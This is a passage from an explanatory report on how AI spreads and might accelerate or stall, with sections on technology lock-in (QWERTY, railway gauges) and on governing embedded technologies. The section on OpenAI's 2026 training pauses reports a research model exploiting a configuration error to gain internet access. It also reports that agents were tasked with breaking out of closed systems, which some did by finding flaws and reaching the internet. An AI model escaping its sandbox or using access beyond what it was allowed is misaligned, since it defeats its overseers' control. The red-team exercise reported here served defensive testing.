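- finance: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

Nogay says these values are illustrative, not measured, and gives no number for the threshold a sector would have to cross. The formula also leaves out fallbacks, so a power grid whose operators could take over from the AI in ten minutes would score the same as one whose operators did not know how.

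Real measurements by sector are patchy. In the table, "missing" means that no solid measurement supports an answer either way.

| Sector | Wide reach | Deep dependence | Low substitutability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Probably passes, given the large rise in coding activity that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found | Not shown; releases rose much less than activity | Fails between models, since Opus 4.8 stayed available when Fable 5 did not; missing for a return to unaided coding |
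| Finance | Missing for the sector as a whole | Plausible in high-frequency trading, where programs act faster than people can, though Nogay notes that many follow preset strategies; missing elsewhere | Missing |
| Medicine | Partial: Kent Applied gives 27.6% of US health and social care businesses in autumn 2026, up from 18.1% in November 2025 | Missing | Missing |
| Government | Missing; the Census survey covers businesses | Missing | Missing |
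| Energy grids | Missing; some grids use AI to forecast demand and balance loads, but their share is unknown | Missing; Nogay gives only illustrative scores | Missing |

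## Will AI keep spreading, and what could stop it?

AI might spread over several decades, as electricity did. It might instead automate research, including research on AI, and squeeze a century of technical progress into ten years. Or its spread might stall or reverse. AI can improve quickly while spreading slowly for a time, because laboratories can improve it much faster than hospitals and factories can reorganise around it.

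### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. They expect people and institutions to set the pace of change, as in the past. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation. Diffusion starts with early adopters, such as people who make simple apps with AI, and ends when users adapt what they do to the technology.

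The stages move at different speeds. A developer can release a better model within months, but a hospital has to test it, train staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Narayanan also warns that tests of models do not measure how useful products are, so higher test scores may change little in the hospital.

The usual precedent is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, yet electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery around 1900, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share passed half only in the early 1920s, when electrification also began to show in manufacturing productivity.

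Replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor saved little, because the motor still had to turn long overhead shafts all day, and the machines still had to stand beside the shafts that drove them by belt. Putting a motor on each machine let owners build on one storey, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one section without stopping the rest. But these changes usually required a new building, and few owners would scrap a mill that still made money.

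First use of AI has spread quickly among firms because they can subscribe to a chatbot in minutes. This precedent fits better for reorganising work around AI, which few firms have attempted.

Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in later essays. *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) argues that crossing a capability threshold will not bring sudden impacts. *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) observes that scientists publish ever more papers without a matching rise in progress, and asks whether AI could make this worse. If it could, the amount of research produced easily with AI would be a poor guide to discovery.

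*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that AI's impacts may well be gradual at first, but that this would not show that AI is like past technologies. The objection is fair, because a slow process and an accelerating one can look much the same in their early years, and because AI, unlike an electric motor, could help design its successor.

### From automated research to a century in a decade

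*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from the difference in growth between human and AI research. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year and companies install 2.5 times as much capacity to run models. While AI does only a small share of all research, that growth hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

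The next step is to ask how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would take. They use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4 because ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If S grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

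A century of progress in a decade means ten times that, or 12.5%. To reach 12.5% at once, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold (10 to the power 1/0.75). To stay there while ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year, a further 29-fold over ten years, for a total of about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year once AI has matched human researchers, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which would be far more than needed.

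The margin depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratories, equipment and waiting time. They argue that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and that fast progress in mathematics or computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. But in a footnote they consider what happens if researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel and have to wait for results. Under that assumption, ten million times the effort speeds up progress only slightly more than tenfold, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear", especially once ideas also get harder to find.

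They still think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow down. They expect industry to speed up next, as robots build factories that make more robots, with output doubling every few years or even months.

### Has AI begun to accelerate itself?

AI could also improve the software behind AI in a feedback loop, without new chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that this loop would accelerate once AI could do the research. Most technologies produce only a weak loop of this kind. For example, the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 presumably saved Xerox's engineers some time on the next model, but copiers did not improve explosively as a result.

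*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists model an infection. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. Fast progress does not prove that the number exceeds 1, because more productive researchers can speed up progress without changing the number. Self-amplification can also end as improvements become harder to make.

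Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how close AI is to that point. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. This requires that

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

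They estimate the return to research at 1 and the gain from better algorithms at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The product exceeds 1 if one extra index point raises research effort by more than about 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is roughly 0.15.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess at the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. They conclude that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though it may be moving towards one.

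The result is less secure than it looks, because 9% is an average. If the first eight points had produced none of the fourfold gain and the last eight all of it, each recent point would have been worth about 19%, above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if their other figures stayed the same. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so total research effort may be growing faster than they assume. If so, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. Two of the researchers had already called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, and said they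 could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Other evidence is mixed. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. AI agents generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. The easy gains may also run out. If software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double the software's speed.

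Compute is probably the most serious obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others showing that algorithms have improved mainly at large scale. If new algorithms help only with ever larger training runs, progress will stall when the runs stop growing. That would undermine the conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for a decade after training compute stops growing. But researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs simply because they had the compute.

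A loop in which AI improves AI could also stay narrow. AI might become very good at making AI programs more efficient, because a computer can check the result within minutes, but it might improve much less at running a clinic. Test scores would then rise rapidly while most of the economy changed slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of AGI disagree partly because they describe different events. Those below come from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; a 2025 METR survey of experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions; the forecasting site Metaculus; MacAskill and Moorhouse; and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

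| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| METR survey, August 2025 | Effective compute (chips plus better algorithms) growing three times as fast | By 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | None stated |
| Metaculus | A system that passes set tests, including robotics and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it | Mid-2030, as of February 2025; October 2032, as of July 2026 | None stated |
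| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | AI collectively able to do almost all the thinking that research requires | Likely within two decades, possibly within one | Current trends do not stop early |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100, which the expert panel gives an 80% chance |

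The estimate in the last row is conditional. An 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2050, implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Clark's forecast and the institute's could both be right. An AI could build its successor in 2028 and AI could still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher in 2045, if the cycle of AI building better AI improved only a narrow set of skills. None of these events meets this report's definition of AGI, which requires AI to do every task as cheaply as a human.

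### Power, chips and money

Shortages are more likely to slow AI's spread than to reverse it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they hit limits on power and other inputs. At their recent growth rate of about 4.5-fold a year, they would reach those limits in roughly six years, around 2031. Developers could still improve their algorithms after that, and customers could keep using the models they had.

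A collapse of investment could do more damage. AI companies fund much of their research with investors' money, expecting future revenue, and training costs cannot outgrow the economy for ever. When the telecoms boom ended around 2001, the fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and later buyers got them cheaply. AI chips lose their usefulness within a few years, so a bankrupt data centre's building and power connection would hold their value much better than its machines. Existing models would remain available as long as someone could pay to run them.

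War could cut off the supply of chips, because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced ones. Under a blockade, existing data centres would keep running but couldn't replace their chips, and governments would probably reserve much of their capacity for the armed forces. War can also speed up a technology's development. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* describes how the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, led to heavy spending on science with military potential. So AI could disappear from ordinary offices while armies expanded their use of it.

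### Could people refuse it?

Jedlička criticises accounts of AI's future in which every reaction reinforces the trend and nobody organises against it. People respond to what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. He uses the term "social singularity" for a rupture in which the expectation of superhuman AI disrupts society before such AI exists, and perhaps even if it never does. His historical cases show that such reactions happen, but we cannot infer from them how likely a social singularity is.

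Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. But a cancelled project may reappear in another county or country, so these figures do not show how much capacity the opposition prevented.

Nuclear power shows that a country can give up a major technology while others keep using it. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990. France kept running its own. Italy could still get electricity by burning gas and importing power. A country would find it harder to give up AI once it had no other way to do the work AI was doing.

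### When many services fail together

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions that share models or infrastructure may fail at the same time. Suppose ten hospitals use AI to decide which patients to see first, and each system fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all ten will practically never fail on the same day, so patients can go to another hospital. If all ten use the same model and it causes every failure, they all fail on the same one day in a hundred. Each hospital fails as often as before, but when one fails, patients can't turn to the other nine.

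This argument describes a risk, not something that has happened, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not establish the rest. People also do not usually abandon a technology when it fails for many users at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Businesses repaired their computers and kept using security software. An AI failure that killed many people could lead to a ban, but it could equally lead governments to require backups, which would make AI safer to depend on.

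### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses offer some evidence on whether anyone can slow AI down. For two weeks in August, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

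OpenAI has ended that second pause too, restarting training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but the pause must have begun around 20 September.

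During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research systems. Some of them found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. The agents helped OpenAI find weaknesses that it had to fix before it could restart. OpenAI fixed them and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

The pauses show that a leading company can quickly stop expensive work when it sees a specific danger. They are much weaker evidence about a long slowdown, because OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and it had strong commercial reasons to keep the interruption short. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so it would have grown by around 4% in 11 days. The government-ordered suspension of Claude Fable 5 was also short and left other models on sale. Nobody has yet tested whether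 rival companies or governments would all hold back for a year.

### What to look for by 2031

The view that AI will spread slowly would gain support if AI's test scores kept rising while few firms redesigned jobs around it. Productivity should then improve first in new firms that build their work around AI, much as it improved in new factories built for electric motors. A large rise in the number of AI users would not be enough to confirm or rule out this view.

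The best test for rapid transformation is whether AI progress speeds up while spending on researchers and compute stays flat. If spending also grows, it may explain the faster progress. AI companies could help by publishing how efficient their algorithms have become and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI. They could also give randomly chosen teams a better model and measure how much more those teams achieve than other teams. Even a clear acceleration in software would not be enough to support MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, which also requires discoveries to come much faster across many fields of science.

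A halt would show up as falling use, not just slower growth. Firms would cancel AI services and rehire people to do the work, or owners would stop replacing AI chips and the world's working stock would shrink. If several companies across several countries paused AI development for many months despite having the money and chips to continue, that would be evidence that people can stop it on purpose.

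## How do markets lock in a technology?

A technology that has begun to spread can shut out its rivals if it has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. For example, engineers learn from the machines already in use, so later buyers get better ones. A technology may also have network effects, which make it worth more to each user when others use it too, as with a telephone, which is useless to someone who has nobody to call. Many other goods become less attractive as more people adopt them. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as its use grows, because builders take the best dam sites first, and buyers then turn to other sources.

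*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't mind whether they drive on the left or the right. At first they use both sides, but when one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the other drivers join it. The winning side may not be the better one, and a small payment to individual drivers would not get them to change.

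### A race between two technologies

Arthur then sets up a model in which two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each buyer keeps an old machine until it wears out, then picks A or B for good. Half the buyers prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. To a buyer who prefers B, the technologies are worth

A: a + s × (number who have chosen A)

B: b + s × (number who have chosen B)

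Here a and b are what the buyer would get from each technology if nobody else used it, with b larger than a, and s is the value that each earlier adopter adds. The buyer gives up on B and chooses A when

A's lead over B > (b − a) ÷ s

Only the size of A's lead affects whether a buyer who prefers B chooses A, so a market split 1,011 to 1,000 has the same effect as one split 11 to 0. Swapping A and B gives the lead at which buyers who prefer A choose B.

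Suppose each kind of buyer values their favourite technology 10 units more than the other, and each adopter adds 1 unit to a technology's value. At a lead of 10, a buyer who prefers the trailing technology values both equally, and we assume they stick with their favourite. At a lead of 11, even these buyers choose the leader, so the market is settled. Until then, A's lead rises by one with each buyer who prefers A and falls by one with each who prefers B, like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses. A gambler takes 11 × 11 = 121 tosses on average to get 11 ahead or 11 behind, so the first 121 buyers, on average, determine what everyone after them chooses. If each adopter adds 2 units, a lead of 6 is enough, which takes 36 adoptions on average.

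Someone who knew every buyer's tastes, but not the order in which the buyers would arrive, could predict that one technology would take all of the later market but not which one. Arthur calls the missing facts "small events". They need not be random, since each machine may wear out on a particular day for good reasons, but they are too minor for anyone studying the market to have recorded.

The more popular technology usually wins, but not always. If 55% of arrivals prefer A, then

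chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + (0.45 ÷ 0.55)^L)

where L is the lead that settles the market. With a lead of 11 the chance is about 90%, and with a lead of 6 it is about 77%. Stronger increasing returns therefore settle the market sooner and leave more to luck. Loyalty matters as well as popularity. If buyers are evenly split again, but those who prefer A value it 20 units more highly and those who prefer B still only 10, B needs a lead of 21 to win and A needs 11. A then wins about two times in three.

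The model also shows why a subsidy works much better early on. When A's lead reaches 11, buyers who would otherwise prefer B value A just 1 unit more than B, so a subsidy for B of slightly more than 1 unit would win them back. After another 100 buyers have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed 101 units. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to revive the loser could drive out the winner, so a government that wanted to keep both would struggle to set the right amount.

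Even with increasing returns, two competing technologies can share a market if both stop improving after a while. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, coexisted until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient, but the mule could spin a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

So far neither technology has been better for everyone. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gives an example in which the worse one wins. All buyers have the same tastes here, and each gets the value shown for the number who chose that technology before them:

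| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses technology A, which is worth 10 units, over B, which is worth 4. Every later buyer does the same, because B stays at 4 while nobody uses it. The hundredth buyer gets 19 units from A but would have got 31 from B if the others had chosen B. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits the 1989 article, which has more than 13,000 citations, with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions.

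### How railway gauges spread

Buyers in Arthur's model choose only once, so lock-in occurs without switching costs. A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to move to an alternative. In real markets, these costs keep existing users from leaving while increasing returns attract new ones.

The economic historian David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, names three conditions that together can lock in a technology. Its parts must fit one another, which he calls technical interrelatedness. It must have economies of scale, so that the whole system costs each user less as more people use it. And investments in it must be hard to reverse.

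Railway gauge meets all three. Wheels have to fit the track, so a company that replaces a worn-out wagon needs another of the same gauge. Railways that share a gauge can run trains over one another's lines without transferring cargo. Changing the gauge means altering track and rolling stock together, preferably at the same time as neighbouring railways. The economic historian Puffert points out that none of the gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in use, so the durability of the original rails and wagons can't explain why the gauge has lasted.

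More than half the world's railways now use George Stephenson's coal-tramway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, though most engineers have favoured a broader one. Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester line proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert thinks the later history of gauge might have been very different if they had won.

New railway lines nearly always used the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers would have preferred another. The first line in a new region had nothing to match, so its gauge depended more on who built it and when. From the late 1830s, many engineers chose broad gauges to make room for more powerful locomotives, but better locomotive design soon removed most of that advantage. From the 1860s, others chose narrow gauges, which allow tighter curves and so need fewer bridges and tunnels in hilly country. Each gauge then spread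 outwards until it met a different one.

North America had six railway gauges in wide use by the 1870s. It soon settled on one because long-distance traffic was growing and railway companies merged or cooperated. Railways in the southern United States converted in 1886. Other places waited until their networks were large and expensive to change. Australia and Argentina still have three regional gauges each, and Spain has put off a conversion estimated to cost $5 billion.

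Railway gauges spread much as Arthur's model suggests, since nobody owned a gauge and builders could not see far ahead. But several regional winners emerged rather than a global one, because a railway benefits only from matching the lines it connects to. According to Puffert, the differences between regions have cost far more than any defect in Stephenson's gauge. He blames the builders' inability to foresee how networks and technology would develop, rather than market failure.

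### The dispute over QWERTY

The most disputed case is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his typewriter in the late 1860s and early 1870s because the metal bars that struck the paper jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival makers soon had designs that did not jam in this way. Some used a keyboard called "Ideal", which put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where typists rest their fingers. Those ten letters can spell more than 70% of English words.

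In David's account, touch typing gave QWERTY its decisive advantage. The method appeared in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard they expected to find in offices. Rearranging a machine's keys cost much less than retraining a typist, so manufacturers adapted to typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of rival designs began to offer QWERTY too.

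David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in 1932. The Navy reported that retrained typists' extra output repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to the Dvorak keyboard. They showed that the dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman told Puffert he would put it at about 10%. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as AZERTY, were highly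 efficient adaptations to their users' needs and technical problems.

Even a real advantage may not justify switching. Suppose a typist loses four weeks of work to retraining. A keyboard that is 5% faster makes up the lost work in 80 weeks, a 10% faster one in 40 weeks, and a 2% faster one in nearly four years. An employer whose typists usually leave within a year would lose money by retraining them for the 5% faster keyboard, although a typist with a twenty-year career ahead would gain. David argues that businesses also have little reason to pay for a skill that workers can take to another employer.

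Liebowitz and Margolis were less successful in challenging the account of how QWERTY first won. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have offered typing lessons with their machines, but Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that anyone did so when touch typing was new. QWERTY's rise may therefore have depended on chance events in the early teaching of typing, even if the resulting loss was small.

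### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that people use evidence for modest claims about path dependence to support a much stronger one. They distinguish three degrees:

- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but causes no loss. If left and right are equally safe, the islanders lose nothing by all driving on the left.
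- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when making it. Most gauge builders were in this position.
- **Third-degree:** people end up with a worse outcome although a better one was feasible and someone knew, or could have known, about it. They could have avoided the error, or could still correct it for less than the benefit.

In *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular account in Reason, Liebowitz and Margolis call the strongest claim "the juicy version of the theory" because it implies that we cannot trust markets. QWERTY would be an example of this claim if Dvorak's keyboard really repaid the cost of retraining in ten days. Showing that people still use the keyboard of the 1890s supports only the weaker claims.

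Liebowitz and Margolis think that avoidable error is rare because somebody can usually profit by preventing it. In the example where everyone chooses A, suppose one company owns B and nobody owns A. The company could pay the first ten buyers 6 units each and the next ten 3 units each, which would bring B's value up to A's 10. The following ten would need almost nothing, because B would then be worth 10 without a payment. After spending about 90 units, the company would have made B the better choice for everyone else, and it could charge the last 70 of 100 buyers up to 840 units in total. This works only if the company foresees how much B will improve and has enough money to wait for the profit. It also needs a patent or some other way to stop rivals from selling B to the later buyers.

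Buyers may also look ahead. Suppose each buyer's benefit depends on how many people eventually use the technology, as with telephones. Buyers' expectations could then lead them to either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if everybody knows the figures and expects more than 30 users, everybody will choose B. But if each buyer expects all the others to choose A, choosing A is also sensible, because a lone user of B would get only 4 units. Arthur also found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

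Their main historical evidence is the contest between two formats for home video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for about two years. Its rival, VHS, had a larger cassette and a longer recording time. When the US company RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in 1977, Betamax could record for only two hours, which was too short for an American football game. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax therefore lost, despite its early lead, to the format that most customers preferred.

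Longer recording times helped VHS take the lead, and increasing returns then made that lead much harder to challenge. Puffert describes research by Cusumano and colleagues showing that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it. Later, video rental shops stocked more films for the format with more users, which eventually led Sony to withdraw Betamax.

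### David's reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objects that almost nothing can fit the definition of third-degree path dependence. If everyone would be better off after paying all the costs of a move, including the cost of organising it, rational people would soon make the move. He and Arthur use "lock-in" for a stable situation that people leave only when something from outside changes it.

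Pesticide use can become locked in locally. Some farmers rely on predatory insects to eat harmful ones, but pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields kills the predators. A farmer can't easily change methods alone, and persuading the whole district may cost too much. Cowan and Gunby, whose research Puffert summarises, found that new pests and growing resistance to pesticides have sometimes broken this lock-in.

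David's second objection is that high switching costs may result from the earlier choice. Suppose a wider gauge would save a country $200 million over the life of its railways. It would have cost $1 million extra when the first line opened, but converting now would cost $500 million. Keeping the old gauge is the right decision today, yet the country is $199 million worse off than it could have been. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this an avoidable error only if someone could have known about the savings when the line opened.

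The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, argues that once researchers have found network effects in a market, economic theory no longer gives them grounds to presume that the best technology won, so anyone who says it did should supply the evidence. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked him why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David considers this test circular, because the most profitable keyboard for one firm in a world full of QWERTY typists need not be the one that would have served everyone best. He is right about the original choice, but McCloskey's question is a fair test of whether a large employer would gain by switching now. Rejecting the presumption that the best technology won also does not establish that the market chose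 badly.

The contest between two technologies can also decide which company earns the profits and which workers keep their jobs, even when both technologies are equally good for users. David and Puffert both complain that the three degrees leave this out. David would have governments improve the available information and, where increasing returns are strong, try to delay commitments that would be hard to undo, but he does not conclude that they should pick the winning technology.

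### What a claim of harm must show

To show that a market has locked in a harmful technology, a critic must show that people knew, or could have known, about a better alternative while they could still choose it. The gains from that alternative must also exceed the costs of switching, including those of getting everyone to move together. Neither long dominance nor an accidental start is enough to prove lock-in of this kind. The same standard applies to AI chips and models.

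British coal wagons come closer to meeting it than QWERTY does. Britain's railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them in 1915. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert reports, estimated that replacing them with larger modern wagons under railway control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% on the investment. The historian Van Vleck had defended the small wagons because they suited small deliveries and saved on road haulage, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from small deliveries.

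The railways could not easily realise those gains. Collieries and others owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways either to haul them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The savings would also have been small until a large share of the old wagons had been replaced. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and replacement followed quickly.

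A better alternative therefore existed, and people knew about it decades before they adopted it. But Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier, against the wishes of the people who benefited from them, so Puffert leaves open whether this was an avoidable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense.

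## Why is an embedded technology hard to govern?

Parliament could have regulated the size of Britain's coal wagons most cheaply when the first railways opened, but nobody then knew what size railway companies would later want. By the time people knew, collieries owned many of the small wagons and the law protected them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that attempts to control a technology generally run into this problem. Early on, a society can still change the technology but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

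*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people learn what a technology does by putting it into products, using it on a large scale and building other activities around it. These steps also make the technology expensive to change, so a government that waits for better evidence loses some of its ability to act on that evidence.

### Decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct, a property he called corrigibility. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. He wanted governments to keep several technical options open, and to choose technologies where mistakes come to light quickly and make little difference to the final result. He also wanted a low "control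 cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. If nobody could estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs.

Suppose a city expects to need another 1,000 megawatts of electricity in ten years. It can commit $1 billion now to one large power station, or order ten small ones at $120 million each as demand grows. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost $200 million more. If the city needs only half the power, it can stop after five small stations and save $400 million compared with the large one. The small stations are cheaper on average unless the forecast has at least a two in three chance of being right. Collingridge argued that nobody can honestly state such odds early in a technology's life, which is a reason to pay something for flexibility.

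To avoid shortages, planners often assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations. Customers then get used to plentiful power and use more of it, so the forecast appears correct. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". He found inflexibility in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the US space shuttle, all of which had features such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. Competition can add to the inflexibility, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop exploring others.

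Critics have objected that Collingridge treats technology and society as separate, with society trying to control technology from outside. One of them, Kiran, argues that the choice between acting early and acting late is too simple, since engineers, users and regulators can all influence a technology while it is being developed. Collingridge replied that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling make a criticism that is harder to answer, which is that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence a decision against powerful interests. For example, a power station may be easy for its owner to close, while the people living next to it have no say.

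The dilemma can also overstate how little people know early on. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale. But one scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment, and Genus and Stirling note that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Officials' choice of whose evidence to accept was a bigger problem in that case than a lack of warnings.

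### Momentum

The US historian Thomas Hughes studied how electricity systems grew between 1880 and 1930 and concluded that they acquire "technological momentum". *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) recounts how engineers learn the skills a system needs, manufacturers set up factories to make its parts, and banks come to depend on its success. Regulators and universities adapt to it as well. All of them then have reasons to keep the system growing in the same direction.

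This is different from technological determinism, which Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. His main evidence against it is a comparison of Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single electricity system with several large power stations, while Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. British science and engineering were just as good, but since 1882 Parliament had passed laws that protected the powers of parishes and other local authorities, and a large system would have crossed their boundaries.

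If technology determined society, the two cities should have ended up with similar systems. According to the theory of technological momentum, politics can shape a system while it is young, but the system constrains politics more as it matures. Politicians can still act on a mature system. Parliament created a national grid in 1926, but engineers then had to connect and convert the varied equipment that earlier laws had encouraged companies to build.

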